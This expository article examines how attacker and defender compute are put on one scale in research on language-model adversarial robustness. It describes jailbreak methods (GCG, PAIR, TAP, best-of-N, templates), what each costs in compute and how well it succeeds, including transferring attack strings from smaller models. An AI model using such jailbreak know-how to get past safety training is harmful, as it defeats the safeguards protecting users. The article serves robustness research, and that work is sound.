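# Putting attacker and defender effort on a common scale in studies of how AI robustness scales

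## What it means to compare attacker and defender effort

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep behaving as intended when someone chooses its input to make it fail. With language models, an attacker who tries longer usually gets further, and a developer who does more defensive training usually forces the attacker to try longer. A small body of research measures both kinds of effort, plots them against each other, and extends the trend to estimate which side gains as effort grows. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* for models spanning three orders of magnitude in size, and found that attackers outpaced defenders at every size they studied. How far such a finding generalizes depends on how one counts effort.

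### Attacks, defences and success rates

An adversarial input is an input an attacker has built to make a model err, such as a spam email with a few odd words added at the end so that a filter lets it through. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. Four families of attack recur in this literature.

- Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) adds a short string to the prompt and improves it step by step, guided by the model's own gradients, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals.
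- Best-of-N sampling submits many variants of the same request and succeeds if any one of them works.
- PAIR and TAP leave the rewriting to a second language model, which revises the request in the light of the target's replies; TAP follows several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones.
- Template attacks wrap the request in ready-made text, such as a role-play frame.

These attacks require very different amounts of computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran three of them against a chat model with 8 billion parameters and counted the floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that each used. To succeed on half of the test requests, GCG needed about 521 trillion FLOP per request on average, PAIR about 80 trillion and templates about 41 trillion.

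The usual measure of the outcome is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted inputs on which the attack produces the behaviour the attacker wants within a stated budget. The rate depends on that budget. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the plain rate from a version that counts a goal as achieved if any of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 65% of the time, so the same model's ASR could be reported as 10% or 65%. The rate also depends on which inputs are counted. In their classification tasks, Howe and colleagues count only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack, because an error on any other example might reflect the model's incompetence rather than the attack.

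Most of these studies defend the model with adversarial training, which means attacking the model, training it to handle the resulting inputs correctly, and repeating. In each round, Howe and colleagues attack the current model to make 200 new examples, add them to a growing pool, and train on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The defender's effort is the total compute used in all rounds so far.

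All of this happens after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large body of text. The Pythia models that Howe and colleagues used were pretrained on about 300 billion tokens. Some studies report attack and defence compute as fractions of pretraining compute, although pretraining is not specifically a defence measure.

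Power laws appear throughout this subject. A power law has the form A = a × Dˢ, where A might be the effort an attack needs and D the effort already spent on defence. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log A = log a + s × log D, so a power law is a straight line with slope s on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies by ten. When D doubles, A grows by a factor of 2ˢ. If A = 100 × D^0.5, for example, raising defence a hundredfold raises the required attack effort only tenfold. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses the same form to relate the effort of making a model safe to the model's size, and the exponent is again the quantity of interest.

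### Where the idea of a common scale comes from

The comparison began with armies, before language models existed. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces able to attack. If offsetting a dollar of offence costs less than a dollar, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one and the arms race dies down; if it costs more, the race escalates. Jervis separated this from a second question, whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has. Studies of adversarial training address only the first question, about relative effort. In these studies the order of moves is fixed, with the developer training the model before the attacker tries to break it.

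In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A ratio found at one level of spending may not hold at another. If $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, $6 million is not necessarily just enough to beat $2 million.

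In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's and defender's investments. They fix a level of success and find the smallest A that reaches it for each D. Their "ratio-for-success" is D divided by that smallest A, so a larger value means an easier attack. The ratio can change as both sides invest more. They call it offensive scaling if the ratio rises with D, and defensive scaling if it falls. Their simplest example of defensive scaling is a wall along a border. A whole wall costs twice as much as half a wall but is far more than twice as hard to get past, because an attacker can walk around the half wall.

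They also point out that "investment" can mean at least three things: resources such as dollars, capabilities such as armoured divisions, or the loss of welfare that the spending causes. Dollars are easy to count but may need extra assumptions to be relevant to strategy. Welfare is often closest to what a strategist cares about but is hard to measure. No unit is best in every respect, and the same trade-off applies when choosing among FLOP, API charges and hours of skilled labour.

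A second source of this comparison is the work factor from computer security, which compares the effort needed to break a system with the resources an adversary has. For some systems, this effort is easy to calculate. A password of four letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, which would take a person a long time to type but a machine that tries a million a second less than half a second. The effort can't be calculated this way when breaking the system depends on finding an unknown flaw, because no one can say in advance how long the search will take.

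Language models belong with the second group. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the work factor to them, estimating it by running attacks and adding up the compute. This gives only an upper bound on the compute required, since a cleverer attack may need less, and the history of the field suggests that one often does. They cite work in which attacks adapted to the defence got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported failure rates near zero. The work factor also compares the resources an attack requires only with those the attacker has, so it leaves out what the defender spent, which Jervis's question includes.

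### Three kinds of crossover

Once both efforts are on a graph, three different points can be described as the point where the advantage shifts from one side to the other. Two of them lie on the equal-success curve, which shows how much attack effort is needed to reach a fixed ASR on one model at each level of defence effort.

A level crossover is the point where attack and defence take equal effort. For the power law above, A = 100 × D^0.5, with both sides in the same unit, this happens at D = 10,000. At D = 100 the attack takes 1,000 units, ten times the defence, and at D = 1,000,000 it takes 100,000, a tenth of the defence. The slope is 0.5 throughout, so the attacker's position improves steadily as D grows, and the trend does not change at the crossover.

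The slope crossover is the point where the slope of the curve, on logarithmic axes, passes 1. A 1% increase in defence forces an increase in attack of less than 1% below this point and more than 1% above it. Garfinkel and Dafoe draw the same boundary between offensive and defensive scaling, because D/A rises exactly when A grows proportionally more slowly than D. Only a curve that bends on these axes can have a slope crossover, because a straight line has a single slope.

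In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software vulnerabilities, a system has 10 unknown flaws. The attacker and defender search for them independently, each finding one flaw per unit of effort on average, and the defender patches every flaw it finds. If the attacker spends A units of effort and the defender spends D, the attacker expects to find A × (10 − D)/10 usable flaws. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker needs A = 10/(10 − D) units of effort, so the slope of A against D on logarithmic axes is D/(10 − D).

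| Defence effort D | Attack effort A needed | D/A | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |

The slope crossover is at D = 5, and the two level crossovers are at about D = 1.1 and D = 8.9. Between D = 5 and D = 8.9, the attack still takes less effort than the defence, but the trend already favours the defender, so the two measures give opposite answers about which side is winning. Beyond D = 9, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws stays below one, however much effort they spend.

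A slope of 1 means that attacker and defender effort rise by the same percentage, whereas Jervis asked about absolute amounts. Moving from D = 5 to D = 6 takes one more unit of defender effort but raises the attacker's required effort by only half a unit, from 2 to 2.5, even though the slope over that range is at least 1.

There can also be a slope crossover without any level crossover. Suppose one unit of attack effort is equivalent to three units of defence effort. The attacker's effort, measured in defence units, is then 30/(10 − D). This exceeds D at every point on the curve, so both level crossovers disappear, but the slope crossover stays at D = 5. Howe and colleagues' projection mixes slopes and levels. Their slopes are below 1 at every model size, yet they expect that attack could eventually require more effort than defence if larger models keep shifting the curves upwards and to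 the left.

It is doubtful how much of the vulnerability model carries over to language models. Its slope turns upwards because the defender eventually finds most of the flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the set of flaws stays fixed during the contest. Nobody has shown that jailbreaks form a fixed set, and one result in Howe and colleagues suggests otherwise. Models trained against strings added at the end of the text did not reliably resist strings placed at the beginning.

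The remaining kind, a curve crossing, is the budget at which two ASR curves, for two models or two attacks, change order. It needs no defence axis. For example, attack X might succeed on 40% of requests with one try and gain 5 percentage points with each doubling of tries, while attack Y starts at 20% and gains 10. They draw level after four doublings, at 16 tries and 60%. X therefore ranks first in an evaluation that stops at 10 tries, and Y ranks first in one that runs to 30. Neither evaluation shows whether attack takes less effort than defence, because defence effort never varied.

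Ehghaghi and colleagues measured a similar pattern against the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier. Templates reached a 50% success rate with about half the compute that PAIR needed, but after ten queries PAIR had succeeded on 75% of requests and templates on 67%. The experiment stopped there, so it doesn't show whether PAIR would overtake a template attacker who kept going, or how much compute that would take.

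### The choices a study has to make

Anyone who draws such a graph has to settle five things first, and published studies settle them differently.

- The unit. Howe and colleagues and Ehghaghi and colleagues count FLOP. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts the dollars an attacker should expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on a set share of the requests in a whole domain. Hours of human work are a further possibility, and no fixed exchange rate connects them to either.
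- The denominator. A study can report effort as it stands or divide it by something that grows with the model, such as pretraining compute. Canale notes that the threshold for "keeping pace" moves with this choice: it is an exponent of 1 if the safety budget grows in proportion to model size N, and β if the budget grows as N^β. A burden that grows as N^0.8 is therefore affordable under the first budget and ruinous under a budget that grows as N^0.5.
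- Who pays, and how often. A developer pays for adversarial training once per model, however many people then use or attack it. An attacker who runs GCG afresh on each input pays every time, while the finder of a universal jailbreak pays once and can spread the cost over many requests.
- The attack budget, meaning the most effort the evaluation allows per input. If the attack has not reached its target by then, all anyone knows is that the cost exceeds the budget. Statisticians call such a value censored. Ehghaghi and colleagues enter it as infinite.
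- The outcome scale. Howe and colleagues draw their equal-success curves at an ASR of 2%, Ehghaghi and colleagues take 50% as their mark, and Canale works with 10%. There is also the question of whether to plot the ASR itself, which, as Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, observed, saturates near 0 and 1, or its logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), which stretches out the differences at both ends.

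## How the effort curve is drawn and what a change of units does to it

Howe and colleagues drew their attacker-defender curves for classifiers that choose between two labels. An attack on a classifier either flips a correct answer or doesn't, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was harmful enough to count. Most of the classifiers began as Pythia models, which all saw the same pretraining data in the same order and differ mainly in size. The researchers replaced each model's last layer, which scores possible next tokens, with one that scores two labels, then trained the model on 20,000 examples of a task for three epochs (complete passes through the data). The resulting classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Other classifiers came from Qwen2.5, a newer family, and the smallest of these has about 0.5 billion parameters.

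In the Spam task, the model decides whether an email is spam, and in IMDB, whether a film review is positive. In Helpful and Harmless, it picks the more helpful or more harmless of two chatbot conversations. The researchers used a program to generate two more tasks: PasswordMatch, where the model checks whether two strings are the same, and WordLength, where it checks which of two words is longer. In one PasswordMatch example, the system password is "spinodal" and the user has typed "distraught". The attacker adds a few junk tokens after the wrong password to try to make the model grant access, although the prompt includes an instruction to ignore anything that follows.

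All three attacks add a short string to the input without changing the original text. RandomToken draws ten tokens at random, checks whether the model makes a mistake, and draws again until it succeeds or the budget runs out. GCG also works on ten tokens. In each iteration, it uses gradients to shortlist 256 replacements per position, tests 128 candidate strings and keeps the best. BEAST draws its tokens from a separate small language model, so the added text looks less random. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier version of the study, with only the Pythia models and the first two attacks.

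The adversarial training starts from the finished classifier. The attack, GCG, increases from 8 iterations per example at the start to 64 at the end, because a weak attack hardly ever succeeds against a model that has been through several rounds. From about the fourth round on, four fifths of the training examples are attacked ones, and the sampling favours those that are recent or that the model still gets badly wrong. The smallest model trains for 60 rounds, a model with a billion parameters for 8, and the largest for 5. This schedule is meant to give every size a similar amount of compute. The attacks therefore strengthen much more gradually for a small model than for a large one, which matters when comparing sizes.

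### From a training run to a curve

After each round the researchers save a copy of the model, which can be plotted as one point on the curve. The point's horizontal position is the defender's effort so far, including both the search for adversarial examples and the training on them. Howe and colleagues calculate this effort by counting forward and backward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token for a forward pass and 4 for a backward pass.

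To find each point's height, they attack a set of held-out examples with GCG and record the success rate after every iteration. The rate usually reaches the target, 2% in the 2025 version, between two iterations, so they interpolate. If the rate is 1.6% after ten iterations and 2.4% after eleven, the estimate is 10.5 iterations. The height is the compute, in FLOP, that those iterations take on a single input.

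The resulting curves have a slope below 1 at every model size, which is what Howe and colleagues mean when they write that attack scaling outpaces adversarial training.

The curves for larger models lie further up, which on a rising curve is the same as lying further to the left. Suppose a larger model doubles the effort an attack takes at every level of defence effort, and the slope is 0.5 on log-log axes. The defender can then make attacks as hard as before with a quarter of the old defence effort. The long-run forecast depends on this shift continuing, and Howe and colleagues are cautious about it, writing in their abstract that larger adversarially trained models "might give defense the advantage in the long run".

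The slopes looked somewhat different a year earlier, in the 2024 version, which used a 5% target. Howe and colleagues judged that attack and defence grew at about the same rate for the smaller models on Spam, while attack had the advantage on IMDB. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, co-author Gleave (2024) said that doubling the compute for adversarial training doubles the compute an attacker needs. Although this puts the slope close to 1, Gleave pointed out that the figure's two axes are on very different scales and that defence takes orders of magnitude more compute than attack.

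Each figure also has several grey dashed lines of the form y = x + b. Because the axes are logarithmic, attack compute is 10ᵇ times defence compute everywhere on such a line. The lines all have slope 1, so readers can use them to judge whether a curve rises more or less steeply than that. The captions call them "parity lines", but attack and defence compute are equal only on the line with b = 0. On the line with b = −3, the attack uses a thousandth of the defence's compute. A curve that crosses a dashed line therefore hasn't necessarily reached equal compute. The study reports no point where the two are equal, and its 2024 version leaves the comparison of absolute compute to future work, including where attack and defence become equal, "if at all".

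The design would not have allowed a level crossover to appear. One GCG iteration on one input takes roughly the same compute whether the attacker or the defender runs it, so both efforts can be counted in iterations. The strongest GCG attack in the evaluations runs for 128 iterations on each input. The first training round alone takes at least 8 iterations on each of 200 inputs, or 1,600 in total, and a full five-round schedule takes at least 30,000, not counting the compute for the training itself. The defender has therefore used more than twelve times the attacker's maximum for one input after one round, and more than two hundred times after five. Gleave's orders of magnitude result largely from comparing a whole training run with a single attack.

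### Changing the price on one side

Let the curve for one model be A = k × Dˢ, with s below 1. Attack and defence cost the same where D = k × Dˢ, which gives

D* = k^(1/(1−s)).

The attack takes more effort than the defence below D* and less above it. In the earlier example, with k = 100 and s = 0.5, D* is 10,000.

Now put a price on each side's effort. Every unit of attack costs c and every unit of defence costs d, perhaps because the two sides rent different hardware. The bills are equal where c × k × Dˢ = d × D, so the new crossover, still expressed in the original unit of defence, is the old D* multiplied by

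(c/d)^(1/(1−s)).

A change of units does not change the slope of the effort curve. On logarithmic axes, multiplying the attacker's effort by c shifts the whole curve up by log c, and multiplying the defender's by d shifts it right by log d. If both are multiplied by the same factor, c/d is 1 and the crossover stays where it was. Counting both sides' effort in FLOP therefore leads to the same answer as counting it in the electricity those FLOP consume, if the conversion rate is the same for both.

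The effect of a price difference on the crossover depends heavily on the slope. The slopes below are illustrative because the study's text gives no exact values.

| Slope s | D* moves by, if c/d = 2 | D* moves by, if c/d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

The numbers are large because the curve meets the line of equal cost, which has slope 1, at a small angle. The crossover is where the two meet. If the curve has a slope of 0.9 and both axes are drawn to the same scale, the angle is about 3 degrees, so shifting the curve up slightly moves the crossover a long way. At a slope of 0.5 the angle is about 18 degrees. If the slope is exactly 1, the lines are parallel and never meet. Defence then costs a fixed multiple of attack at every level of spending, so a change in relative prices either leaves the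 same side cheaper everywhere or makes the other side cheaper everywhere.

A small error in the estimated slope also moves the crossover a long way. With k = 100, a slope of 0.45 puts the crossover at about 4,300 units of defence, and a slope of 0.55 puts it at about 28,000. Raising the slope from 0.85 to 0.9 moves it from about 2 × 10¹³ to 10²⁰. Few experiments in this field could distinguish a slope of 0.85 from one of 0.9.

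For a single model in this study, the defender would already have passed the crossover. If the slope s is below 1 and the attack already takes far less compute than the defence, then the defence compute D is far above the crossover D*. The ratio of attack compute to defence compute equals (D*/D)^(1−s), so D* can be calculated from the gap between them. The example here uses a round figure of 100 for the gap and a classifier with 2.6 billion parameters, whose developer has used 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on adversarial training, about 0.03% of its pretraining compute. With a slope of 0.5, attack and defence compute were equal at 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, roughly what it takes to train on thirty emails of 300 tokens each. With a slope of 0.9, they were equal at about a hundredth of one floating-point operation. No training run can be that small, so the crossover calculated with this slope never occurred.

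It is safer to ask how many times more effort the attacker's unit would have to represent for the two totals to match at the observed defence level. In this example the answer is a hundred, whatever the slope, because the calculation uses only the measured gap and no extrapolation. This also makes it easy to see the effect of an accounting choice. The height of the curve is the effort of trying one input when 2% of tries succeed, so an attacker who needs one success would have to try about fifty inputs on average. Counting all of those tries would reduce a hundredfold gap to about twofold.

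The constant k has no meaning without its units. If the slope is 0.5, changing both axes from FLOP to trillions of FLOP divides k by a million, although nothing about the model or the attack has changed. A larger k in one study than in another indicates a stronger defence only if the units and the slope are the same in both.

All of this assumes that the exchange rate stays constant along the curve. Ehghaghi and colleagues defend FLOP as the basic unit by arguing that energy, GPU-hours and dollars each equal FLOP multiplied by a factor specific to the hardware or the contract, so rankings carry over. This is sound for ranking several attacks by one attacker on one machine. Comparisons between an attacker and a defender carry over only if the factor is the same for both, and the slope stays the same only if the factor doesn't depend on how much each side buys. Suppose the developer gets a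 volume discount, so that its bill grows as D^0.85. A curve with slope 0.9 in FLOP then has slope 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, against the developer's bill. This discount, which lowers the unit price by about 29% for every tenfold increase in volume, turns a result that favours the attacker into one that favours the defender, even though the model and the attack are unchanged.

### Adding a fixed cost to the defender's bill

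So far D has been the cost of adversarial training alone. A developer could reasonably object that there would be nothing to defend without pretraining, and enter that as well. Call this fixed cost F. The defender's total bill is then D + F, and the slope of the attack cost against the total bill is

s × (D + F)/D.

This follows because, when F is large, a small percentage increase in the total bill, all spent on defence, raises D by a much larger percentage. The slope exceeds 1 whenever D is less than sF/(1−s). This boundary is D = F for s = 0.5 and D = 4F for s = 0.8.

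Real adversarial training falls far below that boundary. Canale reanalysed the training data that Howe and colleagues released and found that reducing the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack on Spam to 10% took defence compute equal to about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. With an illustrative s of 0.5, the slope against the defender's total compute, including pretraining, is about 167 for the smallest model and about 1,670 for the largest. Doubling the smallest model's adversarial training would increase the defender's total compute by 0.3% and raise the attacker's required effort by 41%. The attacker's extra effort relative to the extra adversarial training is the same as before, but the defender's increase is now a percentage of total compute.

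The effect on levels is the opposite, because a higher defender cost makes the defender look worse off. The table uses the earlier curve, A = 100 × D^0.5, with an invented fixed cost of 3,000.

| Defence D | Attack A | A/D | Slope against D | A/(D + F) | Slope against D + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 15.5 |
| 1,000 | 3,162 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 5,477 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1 |
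| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 31,623 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

In a marginal account, the attacker pays ten times what the defender pays at D = 100, and the trend favours the attacker. In a total account of the same runs, the attacker pays a third of what the defender pays at that point, and the trend strongly favours the defender. The total account also has a slope crossover, which the marginal account lacks. It falls at D = 3,000, where attack cost is highest as a share of the defender's total bill. The marginal account's level crossover at D = 10,000 does not appear in the total account. For this curve, any fixed cost above 2,500 keeps the attack cheaper than the defender's total bill at every level of defence.

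The slope in the table therefore crosses 1 because of how costs are counted. It falls below 1, and eventually approaches s, as the fixed cost becomes a smaller share of total spending. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, by contrast, the slope rises above 1 as the defender exhausts the flaws. An author who finds a slope above 1 at low spending and below 1 at high spending should check for a fixed cost before looking for a cause in the model.

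Attackers can have fixed costs too. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a formal model of the cybersecurity arms race, the defender pays c_d for each unit of investment in AI, while the attacker pays c_a for each unit plus a lump sum F for adopting AI at all. In the notation used here, a lump sum G on the attacker's side lowers the slope from s to s × A/(A + G), because G does not change with the defence. When the attack's running cost A equals G, the slope is half of s. A fixed cost on either side therefore makes that side's spending look less responsive, in percentage terms, to the other side's.

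Whether to count pretraining compute as defence effort depends on the decision. For a developer with a finished model who is choosing how many more rounds of adversarial training to run, F is the same whatever they choose, so they should count only the additional compute. A developer who is considering a larger model for the sake of robustness should count pretraining too. The 2024 version of the study shows that enlarging the model would usually be an inefficient way to gain robustness. On IMDB, the task where size helped most, Howe and colleagues found that a 3,000% increase in pretraining compute reduced the success rate of a fixed GCG attack from 99% to 15%, while adversarial training that used less than 2% of pretraining compute reduced it from 95% to 2%.

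The total account also fits another comparison. The 2024 version describes parity as the point at which an attacker would be indifferent between attacking a model and training one without safeguards. That alternative includes pretraining, so the relevant level is roughly F, which is far above D. If a defence made each attack take as much effort as the adversarial training did, attacking would still take thousands of times less effort than training a model without safeguards.

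### How fast the curves must rise with model size

The long-run forecast is about levels, and it compares models of different sizes, so k now depends on the number of parameters N. Let k grow as N^κ, with the slope s the same at every size, and let the developer's defence budget grow as N^δ. Attack cost divided by defence cost then grows as N to the power κ − δ(1−s). For attack to become the more expensive side eventually, this exponent has to be positive:

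κ > δ(1−s).

If developers keep defence compute constant as models grow, δ is 0 and any growth in k meets the condition. If they use a constant share of pretraining compute for defence, δ depends on how pretraining compute grows with N. The Pythia models were all trained on the same data, so their pretraining compute is proportional to N and δ is 1. Compute-optimal training increases tokens in proportion to parameters, so pretraining compute grows as N² and δ is 2.

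Canale's result allows a rough check. The defence compute needed to hold the 128-iteration attack to 10% grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A fixed number of GCG iterations uses compute in proportion to N, so the ratio of attack compute to defence compute grew as N^0.40 along this line. If A = k × Dˢ holds at every size, k must have grown as N^(1−0.6s).

| | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
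|---|---|---|---|
| κ needed if defence spending grows as N | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| κ needed if it grows as N² | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| κ implied by the Spam result | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

If defence spending is proportional to N, the implied growth is sufficient at any positive slope, including every slope in the table, but if spending is proportional to N², it is sufficient only at slopes above about 0.71. The forecast is therefore at least consistent with the data on Spam.

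The growth may be slower than it looks. Canale notes that the training schedule changes with size, and that the extra rounds given to small models, against attacks that ramp up slowly, plausibly inflate the effort measured for them. That would make the exponent of 0.60 too low and the implied κ too high. The exponent also covers only models up to 2.6 billion parameters. The slope may not be constant either. In the 2024 version, Howe and colleagues saw little effect of size on the slope for IMDB but a possible decline for Spam. If s falls as models grow, 1 − s rises, and k has to grow faster to compensate.

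The growth of k also depends on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the compute needed for a 50% success rate against three Qwen2.5 chat models, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, it rose by a factor of about 20 for GCG, 2.8 for templates and 2.5 for PAIR. The largest model has fourteen times as many parameters as the smallest, so these increases correspond to a κ of about 1.1 for GCG, 0.4 for templates and 0.35 for PAIR. With a slope of 0.5 and defence spending proportional to N, GCG would exceed the threshold of 0.5 and the other two would not. These figures are at best a rough indication of κ, because the experiment covered only three sizes and did not vary defence spending. But there is an obvious reason for GCG to need more compute against larger models, since each of its many trial strings has to pass through the target. PAIR uses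 part of its compute on a second model that does the rewriting, which stays the same size. A forecast based on GCG alone therefore describes the kind of attack whose compute grows fastest with the size of the target.

An attacker may also avoid the growth by optimising the string on a smaller model and trying it on the larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and it succeeded on 15% of requests. That is well below their 50% mark but would exceed the 2% target in the classifier study.

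Even where the condition holds, the crossover can require a far larger model. Suppose defence again starts out costing 100 times as much as attack, k grows as the Spam result implies, and defence spending is proportional to N. With a slope of 0.5, attack cost relative to defence cost rises only as N^0.2, so the model has to be ten billion times larger to close the gap. With a slope of 0.9, it rises as N^0.36, and the model has to be about 360,000 times larger. If the developer spends only what is needed to hold the attack at 10%, the factor is 100,000, so a classifier of 2.6 billion parameters would have to grow to 260 trillion parameters.

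## Counting both sides in floating-point operations

Researchers seldom measure FLOP directly. They record how many tokens each model reads or writes and multiply by the standard per-token estimates given earlier. For a model with N parameters and a text of L tokens, these come to:

- forward pass: 2NL
- backward pass: 4NL
- training: 6NL

A forward pass turns an input into a prediction, using about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. A backward pass calculates how the error would change if the parameters changed. It takes about twice as many operations because it needs gradients for both the parameters and the intermediate values passed between layers. Training on an input takes one pass of each kind. These estimates ignore the arithmetic of comparing every token with every other, which is minor for short prompts but grows faster than the length of the text.

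A 7-billion-parameter model that writes a 250-token reply therefore uses 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 250 = 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP, or 3.5 TFLOP (trillion FLOP).

### The cost of one attack step

Ehghaghi and colleagues treat every attack as a loop. The attacker sends a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge, which is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, decides whether the reply is harmful. The loop ends at the first success or after ten queries. The cost of one step is the sum of the costs of the models that run in it:

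- template step = 2 × N(target) × L(reply) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge)
- PAIR step = template step + 2 × N(attacker) × L(attacker)
- GCG step = template step + 131 × 2 × N(target) × L(search)

The attacker model in PAIR is the one that rewrites the prompt, here a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. In GCG, L(search) is the length of the request plus the added string. The factor of 131 covers one forward pass for each of 128 trial strings, plus a gradient computation equivalent to three more. The usual estimate for the gradient is two passes, but Ehghaghi and colleagues add a third for shortlisting replacement tokens, which raises the total by less than 1%.

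These formulas count the target's compute for generating its reply but not for processing the prompt, so a long role-play template adds no more to the total than a one-line request. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) use the same 2NL estimate in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* but count input and output tokens together.

The parts differ greatly in size. The table uses typical lengths of 250 tokens for a reply, 90 for the search and 2,000 for the judge, taken from the ranges that Ehghaghi and colleagues give.

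| Part of a step | Target with 0.5 billion parameters | Target with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 0.25 TFLOP | 3.5 TFLOP |
| GCG search | 11.8 TFLOP | 165 TFLOP |
| One judge call | 32 TFLOP | 32 TFLOP |

A GCG search uses almost fifty times as many floating-point operations as generating the reply it is meant to influence. In a step against the small model, a judge call at the stated length uses more operations than any other part.

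### Risk-compute curves

To compare attacks, Ehghaghi and colleagues plot a risk-compute curve. For each limit on the number of queries (1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10), they record the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average FLOP used per request. Once the attack succeeds on a request, that request adds no more FLOP. Their main summary measure, compute to 50% risk, is the average FLOP per request at the lowest limit where the attack has succeeded on at least half the requests. They ran each attack with ten random seeds on 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, then repeated the tests on 100 requests from JailbreakBench.

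The average includes failed requests, so it understates the compute used per successful jailbreak. If an attack has used an average of 400 TFLOP per request by the time half the requests have succeeded, it has used about 800 TFLOP per success.

Attacks with the same success rate can differ in how much compute they need. Against the smallest Qwen2.5 model, all three attacks succeeded on 99% of requests within ten queries, but reaching a 50% success rate took 20.0 TFLOP with GCG, 15.5 with PAIR and 8.2 with templates.

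Two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, one with extra reinforcement learning for safety, compared differently depending on the attack. Templates succeeded on 86% of requests against the ordinary version and 83% against the safety-trained one, and reaching 50% risk took 21.2 and 24.5 TFLOP respectively, so the extra training helped slightly. Against PAIR, the ordinary version was more robust at low compute and the safety-trained version at high compute. GCG never reached 50% risk on the ordinary version but did so on the safety-trained one after 189 TFLOP. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used natural-language prompts and so did not prepare the model for GCG's strings of odd tokens.

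Some disagreements between the two measures mean little. On JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded on 58% of requests against each of two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3, while the compute to 50% risk was 483 TFLOP for one and 494 for the other. This gap of 11 TFLOP could easily be noise, because the 95% confidence intervals extend about 24 TFLOP either side of the first figure and 20 either side of the second. Ehghaghi and colleagues nevertheless interpret it as a notably higher barrier for the second version.

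When the attack and the size of the target stay the same, each step takes roughly the same compute, so FLOP are little more than a count of steps. In tests on four versions of Tulu 3, saved at successive stages of training, templates needed 9.2 TFLOP to reach 50% against the base model, 52.4 after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, 40.9 after training on human preferences and 25.7 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The last two stages undid part of the protection that fine-tuning had added. Counting queries would have shown almost as well both this and the roughly fivefold range across categories of harm that the study found within the safety-trained Qwen3 model. FLOP are more informative than a count of steps when steps differ in compute, as they do between attacks and between targets of different sizes.

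### Price and resistance

Differences in step cost matter most for the study's comparison of Qwen2.5 models. These are the totals behind the twentyfold rise for GCG and the 2.8-fold rise for templates:

| Target | GCG | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 TFLOP | 8.2 TFLOP |
| 3 billion | 173.7 TFLOP | 13.4 TFLOP |
| 7 billion | 399.7 TFLOP | 22.8 TFLOP |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger Qwen2.5 models are "genuinely more resistant to GCG" and that size gives little protection against templates. But testing a trial string takes 14 times as many floating-point operations on the largest model as on the smallest, so a 20-fold rise in the total means only about 1.4 times as many steps. Most of the increase comes from running a bigger model, and an attacker would need that extra compute even if the model were no harder to fool.

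Howe and colleagues could separate the two because they plotted their attacks against iterations as well as FLOP. Larger Pythia classifiers consistently needed more iterations to reach a given success rate, so they were more resistant in the ordinary sense. Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes needed similar numbers of iterations. In both families, attacking the larger model always took more FLOP.

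The split for Ehghaghi and colleagues also depends on whether their totals include the judge, which their appendix leaves unclear. The formulas include it, at an average of 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per call, or about 32 TFLOP. But templates reached 50% against the smallest model with 8.2 TFLOP, about a quarter of one judge call. The totals also can't consist of the target's replies alone, because ten replies from that model would take at most 3.2 TFLOP at the longest average length given.

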